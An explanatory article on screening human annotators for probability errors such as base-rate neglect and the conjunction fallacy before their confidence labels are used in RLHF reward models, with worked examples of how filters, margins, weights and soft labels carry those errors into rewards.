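# Screening human annotators for probabilistic reasoning before using their confidence labels

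## What a confidence label says and two ways it goes wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when people can tell a better answer from a worse one but can't write down a rule for what makes an answer good. AI companies pay annotators to make these judgments, directly or through data vendors. Some companies also ask annotators how sure they are. The reply, a number such as 80% or a grade such as "fairly sure", is called a confidence label.

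Confidence labels are useful because a firm judgment ought to count for more than a guess. But they are statements of probability, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people make systematic mistakes about probability. Screening raters for probabilistic reasoning means testing them for such mistakes before a developer relies on their confidence labels. The two mistakes that matter most here are giving too little weight to how common something is and judging a detailed story more likely than a part of it. Nearly all the evidence for both comes from psychology experiments, many with students, and very little comes from people whose job is to compare model outputs.

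### From a rater's mark to a reward

In the usual task, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks which response is better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two typical scales. One has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". The other has eight points and no middle, so the rater has to pick a side. Lambert also warns that the chosen response only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. A rater can therefore be sure that A is better than B without being sure that A is true. Some projects ask raters separately how likely a particular statement is to be true.

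The developer uses the marks to train a reward model: a language model with an extra output that gives each response a single number, its reward. Further training then pushes the main model toward responses with high rewards. An assumption from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the rewards to the raters' choices. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is

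P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap that gives a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which statisticians call the log odds of p. The log odds are 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below.

Much of what raters mark is never used to train the reward model. Lambert notes that early projects collected eight grades but reduced them to "A" or "B" for training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that standard reward learning also treats human judgments as uniformly reliable. Some training losses do use the finer grades, and errors in the grades then matter.

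### Three quantities on one scale

A mark near the end of a preference scale could mean that one response is much better than the other (preference strength), that the rater is very sure, or that nearly everyone would agree. These often go together, but they can differ. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take two medicines together. Response A says yes and response B says no. The correct response is far better, since a wrong answer could hurt someone. The rater has no training in pharmacology and thinks there is a 60% chance that B is right, but expects nine in ten other raters to choose B because it sounds responsible. The table compares this case with two others, all with invented figures.

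| Pair of responses | How much better | How sure the rater is | Share who would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite advice on mixing two medicines | Much better | 60% | 90% |
| The same answer with and without a spelling mistake | Barely better | 99% | 97% |
| A rhymed and an unrhymed poem, judged by a lover of rhyme | Much better | 95% | 50% |

On a five-point scale, the rater makes only one mark for each row. A rater who is torn about the medicines may well mark a tie, even though the pair is not a tie. Another rater with the same beliefs may mark "B much better". Neither has misused the scale, because nobody told them which column it was meant to record.

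*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) shows why choices alone cannot separate how strong a preference is from how hard it is to judge. The paper uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that divides the reward gap by a noise level, q, which depends on the prompt. A gap of 1 with q = 1 gives a 73% chance of picking A, and so does a gap of 3 with q = 3, so a large difference that is hard to judge can look the same in the choices as a small difference that is easy to judge. Khorasani and colleagues therefore take preference strength from the raters' grades and estimate the noise separately with a small network. They use real preference data, but the network infers the uncertainty, and raters do not report it. They also warn that the fitted value may reflect unclear prompts or model error as well as doubt among raters.

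Another mistake is to use a rater's own certainty as the Bradley–Terry probability. That probability is the chance that a rater picks A, which is close to the last column of the table. In the medicine case, the substitution changes 90% to 60%. A well-designed confidence label covers only the third column, and it needs a separate question.

### Base-rate neglect

Even a clearly worded question about certainty can get a poor answer. The base rate of an outcome is how common it is before anyone looks at the particular case. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1996) use "base-rate neglect" to mean knowing the base rate, at least roughly, but ignoring it or giving it far too little weight.

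Suppose that in a labeling task, 5% of a model's answers contain a fabricated citation, a reference to a work that does not exist. Raters have learned a warning sign, such as a journal title that looks slightly wrong. The sign appears in 80% of the answers with a fabricated citation and in 10% of the rest. If a rater sees the sign, how likely is the answer to contain a fabricated citation?

Out of 1,000 answers, 50 contain a fabricated citation, and 40 of those show the sign. The other 950 are clean, but 95 of them show it too. So 135 answers show the sign, and the probability that one of them contains a fabricated citation is 40/135, or about 30%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. A rater who ignores the base rate compares only how often the sign appears in bad answers (80%) and in clean ones (10%), and says 80/90, or about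 89%. That would be correct if half of all answers contained a fabricated citation.

In log odds the same calculation is an addition:

- The base rate of 5% has log odds of ln(5/95), which is −ln 19, or about −2.94.
- The sign is eight times as common in bad answers as in clean ones, which adds ln 8, or about 2.08.
- The total is −0.86, and a probability of 30% has just those log odds.

The rater who says 89% has left out the first line, so their log odds are too high by ln 19, about 2.94. If the sign is absent, the correct probability is 1.2% and the neglectful rater says 18%. The error is 59 percentage points when the sign is present and 17 when it is absent, but in log odds it is 2.94 both times. For a flaw found in 1% of answers it would be ln 99, about 4.60, so neglect causes larger errors for rarer flaws. Rewards are on the same scale. A reward gap of 2.94 corresponds to a 95% preference,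 while no gap corresponds to 50%, so an error of this size would be serious if it carried over in full to a reward model.

People generally underweight a stated base rate but do not ignore it, according to Kahneman and Tversky. In their original experiment, participants read short descriptions of people, supposedly drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. Some were told that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, this difference should shift every answer by about 1.7 in log odds, but the answers shifted only a little. In later experiments, participants used the base rate more when it came after the description, when it varied from trial to trial or when they were encouraged to think like statisticians, though still less than Bayes' rule requires. A rater who gave the base rate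 half its proper weight in the citation example would say about 65%.

Raters seldom hear a base rate stated. They pick it up by working through hundreds of items, and that experience may not teach them to use it. In a 1988 experiment by Gluck and Bower, which Kahneman and Tversky describe, participants diagnosed imaginary patients for 250 trials, with immediate feedback, when one disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards they estimated how often the rare disease went with each symptom, and they answered as if the two diseases were equally common. This was a laboratory task rather than a labeling job, and raters who get no feedback could do worse. However, a rater who has no idea how common fabricated citations are lacks a fact that the team can supply, which is different from neglecting a known base rate.

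### The conjunction error

Judging "A and B" more probable than A alone is a conjunction error, because A holds in every case where both hold. The best-known demonstration is the Linda problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda as a woman of 31, outspoken and very bright, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

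Tversky and Kahneman explain that people make this mistake because they judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds much more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, so the added detail makes the statement seem more likely, even though it makes it less likely. When they told people only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

They tried several ways to eliminate the error. When participants rated each statement on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The figure fell to 57% when the shorter statement included the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and to 56% when participants chose which statement to bet on. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, it was 36% on the rating scale. But training helped only when the two statements were presented side by side. Doctoral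 students in decision science who had taken advanced probability courses made the error 85% of the time when the same two statements were in a list of eight. Physicians who ranked a patient's possible symptoms made it 91% of the time on average. Rating work is probably more like the long list than the isolated pair, since no one pairs up the claims in a response for comparison.

In labeling, the likeliest form of the mistake concerns a response with several claims. Take a response that makes three independent claims, each 90% likely to be true. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. People often seem to average the parts instead, according to research that Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014), in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, review, and a rater who averages will say 90%. With ten such claims the right answer is 35% and the average is still 90%.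 In log odds the overstatement grows from 1.2 to 2.8. Where complete neglect of a given base rate produces a fixed error, averaging produces one that increases with the number of claims, and so it flatters long answers. (The figure of 73% depends on independence. If the claims tend to be true or false together, the right answer is higher, though never above 90%. If no two of them are ever false at once, it is 70%, the lowest it can be.)

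A rater who thinks the more detailed of two responses is more likely to be right is not necessarily making an error. Probability theory rules that judgment out only when the more detailed response includes all of the other's claims. If response A contains only the claim that a bridge opened in 1931, and response B adds the engineer's name, B cannot be more likely than A to be wholly true. But if A dates the opening to 1931, and B dates it to March 1933 and names the engineer, neither response includes all of the other's claims. The detail in B may then be evidence that it is right, because a writer who has looked something up can usually supply the month. Such detail is weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can supply a month without having looked anything up, but it may still have some value.

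It is also not an error to prefer the detailed response because it is more useful. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to contain the result. They suggest that people who are unsure choose the message with the highest expected value, which is its value if true multiplied by the probability that it is true. A rater who marks the fuller answer as better may be doing the same, which is legitimate. The rater or the team makes a mistake when they take that mark to mean that the fuller answer is more likely to be correct.

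It is hard to tell from these studies how often raters would make this error. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to elicit it and say that their results do not estimate how common it is. Winman and colleagues offer a better guide to ordinary material. They drew facts about countries at random from a database, joined them in pairs with "and", and asked 213 adults in Uppsala, Sweden, to judge the single facts and the pairs. Unlike the Linda problem, these items had no stereotype to mislead participants. On average, participants still rated the pair as more probable than at least one of its parts in 50% of cases. Some of these errors must be noise, since random variation in people's estimates will sometimes break the rule, but the result suggests that contrived stories do not fully explain the error.

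### Errors of reasoning or of wording

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has disputed for decades that these are errors. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), he argued that most of them do not violate probability theory, because some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events and would assign none to a single case such as Linda's job. He also objects that "probable" can mean plausible in ordinary English, and that "and" does not always work as it does in logic. *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) cites studies in which some 20% to 50% of participants seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, and on that reading their answer breaks no rule. When experimenters asked how many women out of 100 would fit each statement, the error rate dropped from about 85% to 20% or less.

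Kahneman and Tversky replied that they too had found that asking for counts reduces errors. In their question about heart attacks and age, errors fell from 65% to 25% when they asked for a number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage. They denied that counts eliminate errors, since people also misjudge frequencies. Participants expected four pages of a novel to contain roughly three times as many seven-letter words ending in "ing" as seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, although every word of the first kind is also one of the second. Kahneman and Tversky's earlier paper had also ruled out misreading, since 60 of 62 physicians confirmed that they had taken each symptom as one among several the patient might have. Gigerenzer answered that he had never claimed that all judgments of frequency are sound, and that researchers really needed a theory of when people go wrong. According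 to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, his position is milder than his opponents claimed, because he accepts that standards for single cases can exist but objects that researchers took them for granted.

Wording seems to explain a good part of the Linda result, but not all of it. The phrase "whether or not" rules out the reading in which Linda is not a feminist. It reduced errors by 25 percentage points, about what one would expect if a quarter of the participants had misread the question, but a majority still answered incorrectly.

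The damage to a labeling team is the same in either case, because a rater who reports how plausible an answer sounds adds a number to the dataset that will be mistaken for a probability. The dispute does affect the remedy. If the question is at fault, a team that excludes raters for their answers will lose people who reason well, when it could have rewritten the question, for example to ask for counts.

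### Calibration and coherence

One can check a rater's probabilities for calibration and for coherence. A rater is calibrated if the probabilities match the facts, so that about 70% of the claims the rater gives 70% turn out to be true. The probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they match the facts. Checking calibration requires knowing the right answers, but a conjunction error is a failure of coherence, so one can detect it without knowing anything about Linda.

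A rater can have either one without the other. A rater might do every sum in the citation example correctly but believe that 40% of answers contain a fabricated citation, when the true figure is 5%. After seeing the warning sign, this rater would put the chance of a fabricated citation at 84%. The rater's numbers are consistent with each other but far too high.

Winman and colleagues found the opposite case in Uppsala. They also tested their participants' numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers) and split them into four groups by score. The upper two groups were well calibrated on single facts, with an average confidence close to their share of correct answers, but they made nearly as many conjunction errors as everyone else. Someone from those groups could therefore give trustworthy confidence labels on single claims and still contradict themselves when claims are combined.

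Across all participants, those who made more conjunction errors also tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.39. A coherence test therefore gives a weak hint about calibration, but it can't replace checking a rater's labels against known answers. Even well-calibrated labels may not be useful. A rater who says "5%" about every answer in the citation example is perfectly calibrated and coherent, but doesn't help the developer find the bad answers.

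## How reward models use rater confidence and how much it adds

A badly calibrated confidence label can do harm only if the developer's training code uses it. The most common practice is to discard the label. Other developers use it to decide which pairs to keep, use it to set how hard training pushes two rewards apart, or treat it as a probability and train the rewards to match it. A team should find out which applies to its data before spending anything on testing raters.

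Most of the evidence from preference labeling is about how strongly raters prefer one response over another, and the scales often mix strength with confidence. Meta's scale in *Llama 2* (2023) has four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

### Keeping only the direction

Developers have sometimes improved their models by using preference strength, according to Lambert, but it has not become standard. Most keep only the choice. If the rater chose response A over response B, and Δr is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the loss for the pair (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

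−log σ(Δr),

where log is the natural logarithm and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the Bradley–Terry curve. The loss is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 0.05 when A is ahead by 3. The rater's confidence appears nowhere in it.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, instructed raters to choose "slightly better" when the difference was marginal, and they did so in about 18% of cases. It then treated these choices as ordinary preferences in training.

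Rewards can still reflect how doubtful a comparison is without any rater stating a probability, because the reward model learns from how the votes split. If 70 of 100 raters choose A and 30 choose B, the total loss is lowest when σ(Δr) is 0.7, which means a reward gap of 0.85. Developers rarely collect 100 votes on one pair, but they train a single network on all the pairs, so votes on similar pairs provide some of the same information.

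### Filtering out weak and disputed pairs

A developer can also use the grades to choose the training data and then discard the grades. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one set of rules for this in detail. The researchers' vendor sent each pair of responses to three to five raters, who graded it from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero because the researchers wanted raters to look for small differences instead of staying neutral. Raters had a separate option for pairs in which both responses were too bad to compare.

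For each pair, the researchers took the three grades closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They then excluded two groups of pairs:

- In 10% of pairs, even the three closest grades were more than two points apart. Grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 are an example, since the closest three run from −1 to 3.
- In 22% of pairs, the average rounded to zero. Grades of −1, −1 and 1 give −0.33, so a pair on which two raters slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other was dropped from training.

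The final set contained 7,118 pairs. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw grades to 0.843 after the first exclusion and 0.878 after the second. Some of that rise is automatic, because removing the grade that differs most from the others increases agreement whether or not the rater who gave it was right.

Meta used a simpler filter for its next generation of models, training only on pairs in which raters had rated one response "significantly better" or "better" than the other (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

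Reward models can barely learn to predict which response raters preferred in weak pairs, which is a good reason to drop those pairs. On Meta's own safety test set, the Llama 2 safety reward model picked the preferred response in 94.3% of "significantly better" pairs but only 55.3% of pairs with the lowest grade, where random guessing would get 50%. For the helpfulness model on its own test set, the figures were 80.7% and 54.7%.

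However, weak pairs become more common as models improve, so a strict filter would discard more and more of the data about the current model. Over Meta's 14 batches of data, the share of pairs with the lowest grade rose sharply and the share marked "significantly better" fell, because raters were increasingly comparing two good answers. Some small differences are also real. Wang and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale.

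When a rater's confidence is used as a filter, it affects only whether a pair enters the training set. A rater who says "better" where a more careful colleague would say "slightly better" gets extra doubtful pairs past the cutoff, but once a pair is included, it makes no difference whether the rater felt 80% or 99% sure.

### Margins and weights

A margin keeps the grade in the loss itself:

−log σ(Δr − m),

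where m is a number that the team assigns to each grade. The chosen response now has to be ahead by m before the loss falls to the level that equal rewards would give without a margin. For Llama 2, Meta tried two sets of margins and compared them with no margin on its helpfulness test data. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model agreed with the rater, with the value of m in brackets.

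| Loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 (1) | 67.3 (2/3) | 60.4 (1/3) | 55.0 (0) | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 (3) | 67.5 (2) | 60.5 (1) | 54.3 (0) | 62.9 |

Margins added half a point overall and at most 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. They also pushed rewards toward two extremes, which Meta thought could cause trouble in later training, since that training can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement had diminished as the amount of data grew.

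The margin m changes how strongly training pushes to widen the reward gap Δr between the chosen and rejected responses. The strength of this push is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens, which equals σ(m − Δr). When the rewards are equal, the push is 0.50 without a margin and 0.95 with a margin of 3. When the chosen response is ahead by 3, the push is 0.05 without a margin and 0.50 with one. In both cases, training on a single pair would keep widening the gap in favor of the response the rater chose, so the rater's confidence grade does not set a target gap.

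Inflated grades can still inflate rewards. When raters disagree, the opposing votes limit the reward gap between two responses, but a larger margin makes that gap wider. Suppose 75% of raters choose A, 25% choose B, and everyone gives the same grade. The best-fitting gap is 1.10 without a margin. With the same votes, it rises to 1.78 with a margin of 1 and 3.70 with a margin of 3. The size of the error therefore depends on the margin the team assigned to each grade as well as on the raters.

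Wang and colleagues tried putting the grade outside the logarithm, as a weight:

−m log σ(Δr).

A "much better" pair, with m = 3, then counts as three copies of a "slightly better" pair. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to give the better of two responses a higher score, the plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the weighted loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that could already predict helpfulness, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, in the same order. The gain from weighting came from safety questions and from hard comparisons between good answers, while the score on reasoning fell from 97.9 to 96.0.

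Weighting votes by confidence gives overconfident raters more influence. In the example of the 75% majority, suppose that everyone who chose A marked "much better" and the rest marked "slightly better". The weighted votes are then 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, and the best-fitting gap doubles from 1.10 to 2.20. This is appropriate if the majority really saw a larger difference, but a mistake if they were just more confident by temperament.

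Khorasani and colleagues made a more recent comparison using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They trained models with and without a margin based on the raters' grades, then used an independent reward model to compare the answers to 800 prompts. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with the margin won 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. At 8 billion, it won 54.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 58.2%). They trained each version only once, so the interval leaves out variation between training runs.

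### Soft labels

The remaining use takes the rater's confidence literally. A soft label is a training target that is a probability, q, instead of a plain "A" or "B". The usual loss for such a target is the cross-entropy:

−q log σ(Δr) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δr)).

With q = 1 this is the ordinary loss for a rater who chose A. To find the gap that fits any other q best, take the slope of the loss as Δr changes. The slope of log σ(Δr) is 1 − σ(Δr), and the slope of log(1 − σ(Δr)) is −σ(Δr), so the slope of the whole loss is

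−q(1 − σ(Δr)) + (1 − q)σ(Δr) = σ(Δr) − q.

This is negative while σ(Δr) is below q and positive once it is above, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δr) = q. Solving for the gap gives

Δr = ln(q / (1 − q)),

which is the log odds of the label. If a rater's log odds are too high by some amount, the best-fitting reward gap is too high by exactly that amount.

The citation example shows how large the error can be. Suppose responses A and B give the same answer, but only A supports it with a citation, which shows the warning sign. A is better unless the citation is fabricated, so the probability of fabrication is the soft label for "B is better". The correct label of 30% puts A's reward ahead by 0.86, while the neglectful rater's label of 89% puts B's ahead by 2.08. The reward gap is therefore off by 2.94, and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong response.

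When the warning sign is absent, the same rater says 18% instead of 1.2%. Both figures favor A, so the error doesn't affect a developer who records only which option the rater favors. But training on soft labels puts A ahead by 1.50 instead of 4.45, an error as large as before.

The target reward gap grows faster as confidence approaches 100%. Moving a label from 50% to 60% changes the gap by 0.41, while moving it from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.40. A label of 100% has no finite best gap, so a team that trains on raters' percentages needs to cap them. If raters type "100" whenever they feel sure, those labels will get a target gap of 4.60 with a 99% cap and 6.91 with a 99.9% cap.

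These are the best gaps for one pair with one label. If several raters label the same pair, minimizing the cross-entropy fits the gap to the average of their labels. In the citation example, the labels of one careful and one neglectful rater average 59%, which still puts B, the wrong response, ahead by 0.37. Adding the careful rater's label reduces the error in the gap from 2.94 to 1.24.

Mixing votes with raters' own certainty in one dataset also puts two different quantities on the same reward scale. In the medicine example, the votes would give a reward gap of 2.20 and the rater's certainty a gap of 0.41.

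Reward models have been trained on soft labels, though these need not come from people's stated confidence. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes work by Lee and colleagues that used collected preference probabilities as the target distribution. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated preference strength from the votes of several reward models. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, a margin alone made little difference. Soft labels seemed to help, and the two together worked best. This is some evidence for the loss function, but little evidence about percentages typed by raters.

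### Whether stated confidence adds information

A confidence grade could be worth using even if it is poorly calibrated, provided that it adds information the choices lack. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses and marked each preference as "clear" or "slight". Four raters judged each comparison.

Their method sorts comparisons by some sign of strength and trains the reward model to give larger gaps to those higher in the order. For the stated grades, it compares only preferences from the same rater, so it does not matter if one person says "clear" more readily than another. The researchers tried three signs of strength and averaged the results over 30 training runs. They compared each with ordinary training on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark:

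- With the rater's stated strength, the score rose by 0.6 percentage points. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.414), meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference this large.
- With agreement among the four raters, it rose by 3.0 points. Training on agreement also matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
- The time that raters took to answer, which tends to be shorter for strong preferences, worked poorly. Raters also had to grade several categories and justify their choices, so the recorded times probably measured more than the decision.

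The weak result for stated strength doesn't prove that the grades carry no information. The method can learn only from comparisons with different grades, and the researchers note that an imbalance between "clear" and "slight" limited how many of these it could use. They also attribute the result to noise in the grades. Agreement takes more labeling to measure, because several people must judge the same pair.

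These results may also explain why weighting by strength did better in HelpSteer2-Preference. HelpSteer2-Preference averaged strength over three raters after removing outliers and disputed pairs. Three raters who all mark "much better" produce a 3, while one "much better" and two "slightly better" produce a 2. The strength score therefore partly reflects agreement among raters, and the gain of 1.2 points does not measure what one rater's stated confidence would add.

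Khorasani and colleagues tested stated strength more directly in a September 2026 audit of HelpSteer3, a later preference dataset. They held out one rater's judgment on a pair and kept only cases where all the other raters had chosen the same response. When those raters gave weak grades, averaging between 1 and 1.5 on the three-point strength scale, the held-out rater agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When their average was higher, the held-out rater agreed in all 3,929 votes. The difference between the strongest and weakest groups was 3.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32).

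So stronger grades predict agreement. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the grades carry relevant information, but say that the audit does not show calibration. Nobody attached a probability to "much better", and the audit excluded every case in which the other raters disagreed with each other. A figure of 100% in the remaining cases does not mean that "much better" judgments are always right or even that everyone shares them.

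The perfect agreement in the audit may also result partly from how the data were cleaned. HelpSteer2-Preference dropped pairs whose grades were more than two points apart, and several of the people who made it also made HelpSteer3. If HelpSteer3 used the same filter, then whenever two raters both marked "better", the third must have favored the same response, because an opposing grade would have removed the pair. Disagreement could survive only when the other two raters had both marked "slightly better".

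Researchers can also check whether raters repeat their own choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first said "much better" and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had said "slightly better". The researchers then kept only the "much better" pairs for training and testing.

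The difference is in the expected direction but is not firmly established. Treating the 75 judgments as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −7 to +37 percentage points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the judgments came from only ten people. The study is more useful as a warning about the top grade. Participants were judging what they themselves would like to receive, so they could not be wrong for lack of expertise, yet about a quarter of their "much better" choices did not recur. Some of these may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Converting "much better" to 99% would assume far more stability than this.

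Together, the studies support using grades to sort pairs into stronger and weaker ones, which is enough for filtering and perhaps for weighting. Soft labels also require the raters' numbers themselves to be accurate, and none of these studies tested that.

### More votes or more detailed ones

A team that wants to know how doubtful a comparison is can ask one rater for a probability or several raters for a plain choice. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) compared these approaches in image classification, a simpler task than judging model outputs. Earlier researchers had asked about 51 people per image to sort small, often blurry pictures into ten categories. Collins and colleagues asked about six people per image for the most likely category and its probability. Raters could also give a second category with its probability and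 tick any categories they thought impossible.

Image classifiers trained on the two sets of labels performed about equally well, so the more detailed labels needed roughly one eighth as many people. But they took more rater time. Six detailed labels, at a median of 32 seconds each, took 192 seconds per image, while 51 plain labels, at about 1.8 seconds each, took about 92 seconds, not counting the training that the earlier raters received. Detailed labels make more sense when suitable people are scarce, as in medicine. Collins and colleagues found that detailed labels had the clearest advantage when only one or two raters labeled each image.

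It is also unclear how much the probabilities themselves contributed. The researchers tested this by dropping the percentages and splitting the probability equally between the categories a rater had named. The classifier's error rose only from 1.281 to 1.300 on the earlier project's labels, with margins of about 0.06 on each figure, and from 2.355 to 2.448 on their own labels, again within the margins. They conclude that the percentages help, and error was lower with them in every comparison, but most of the benefit seems to come from letting raters name a second category. They estimate that naming two categories takes 13 seconds per rater instead of 32, and it requires no skill with probabilities.

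Collecting preference data involves a similar choice between many votes on a few pairs and single votes on many pairs. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Judging with Confidence* for autoraters, language models that judge other models' answers. They wanted an autorater to state the percentage of people who would prefer response B. They trained one version on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each and another on 50,000 prompts with one label each, keeping the total number of labels about the same.

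An autorater can learn to state probabilities from single yes-or-no labels because the researchers' scoring rule gives the highest average reward for stating the true percentage. If the autorater states a probability p that a rater prefers B, and the label y is 1 if the rater preferred B and 0 otherwise, the reward is 1 − (p − y)². For example, if 70% of people prefer B, answering 100% earns an average reward of 0.70, while answering 70% earns 0.79, the highest average available.

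The version with 50,000 single labels did better than the version with ten labels per prompt. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the autorater, it agreed with the majority in 87% of comparisons, against 83%, and its stated percentages were closer to the true ones. With Qwen-2.5-7B, agreement was 86% and 83%. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the wider range of prompts.

Two features limit what a labeling team can learn from the study. The labels came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing different personas, so the experiment involved no human doubt or error. The two versions also differed in training method, since the one with single labels used reinforcement learning and the one with ten labels learned to imitate target answers. On comparisons labeled by human experts, Gemma scored 73.2% with single labels and 68.6% with ten, or 72.5% when the ten-label version had also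 learned to write out its reasoning. The advantage of single labels on human judgments is therefore small against the best alternative, and the number of prompts may not fully explain it.

Another way to avoid numbers is to ask raters which of two preferences is stronger, so they don't have to decide what "much better" means. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) use the answers to set margins, so that a stronger preference must have a larger reward gap than a weaker one. But they derived these comparisons from language models' scores or asked a language model to make them. When a language model made the comparisons directly, the trained model wrote better answers but did not become better at telling good responses from bad. The experiment did not test whether people can compare preferences across unrelated prompts.

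### When a test of probabilistic reasoning is pointless

If training uses only which response a rater preferred, a rater who is 51% sure that B is better has the same effect as one who is 99% sure. Screening raters for calibration would then measure something that training doesn't use, and the money would be better spent on a second rater or more prompts.

The exception is a probability error large enough to change the choice itself, as it did for the neglectful rater in the citation example. A team can find such errors without a probability test by using gold items, which are labeling items whose correct answer it already knows, and including some in which a warning sign turns out to be harmless. Results on these items show whether a rater chooses well, regardless of how they would answer the Linda problem, but not why a rater fails.

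What the team should check in raters depends on how it will use their grades:

| Use in training | Effect of an overconfident rater | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | None, unless the error changes the choice | Choices on gold items |
| Filter | More doubtful pairs enter the data | Where the rater draws the line between grades |
| Margin or weight | The rater's choices push harder or count for more | Whether stronger grades go with more reliable choices |
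| Soft label | The best-fitting reward gap is off by the full error in log odds | Calibration, above all near 0% and 100% |

Only the use in the last row clearly requires skill with probabilities. For filters and weights, raters only need to give higher grades to the pairs they are surer of and use the scale in roughly the same way as other raters. Someone who says 99% when they should say 80%, and 80% when they should say 65%, still has the pairs in the right order. A team can correct for this overconfidence by comparing that person's grades only with each other, as Kaufmann and colleagues did.

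Before designing a screening test, a team that already has graded data can check whether the grades improve its reward model. It can train one model with the real grades and another with the same grades shuffled among the pairs, then compare the two on held-out pairs. The shuffled version is a better control than ordinary training because, in the *ResponseRank* experiments, even random strength rankings beat ordinary training on held-out MultiPref data. This was apparently because the ranking loss reduced overfitting, though the advantage did not carry over to RewardBench 2. If real and shuffled grades perform equally well, better-calibrated raters are unlikely to improve that reward model much unless the team also changes how it uses their labels.

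## Whether reward models inherit raters' probability errors

In theory, a soft label passes a rater's error in log odds on to the reward model in full. Whether the probability errors of real raters reach a finished language model depends on four claims:

- Raters make these errors on labeling items as well as on puzzles.
- Most raters err in the same direction, so combining their labels does not cancel the errors.
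- The reward model learns the errors from the labels and would not have had them anyway.
- The language model trained on those rewards makes the errors in its own answers.

Some evidence supports each claim, but most of it concerns other errors, such as favoring flattery. No published study appears to have measured base-rate neglect or conjunction errors in raters and then trained a reward model on the same raters' confidence labels. The closest experiment used simulated raters.

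### Errors on labeling items

The Uppsala experiment found that people make conjunction errors about ordinary facts, and *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that they make them even about imaginary aliens. Raters probably sometimes make them about the claims in a model's answer too.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) comes closest to a direct observation. The researchers used hidden instructions to make language models write in an assertive or a cautious tone, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and checked some of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed more errors when the tone was assertive. They also reported more errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

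The raters thought that answers with fewer claims were more likely to contain a mistake, as a conjunction error would predict. Tone explains this at least as well, since a writer who sounds unsure seems more likely to be wrong. The experiment changed tone and length together, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

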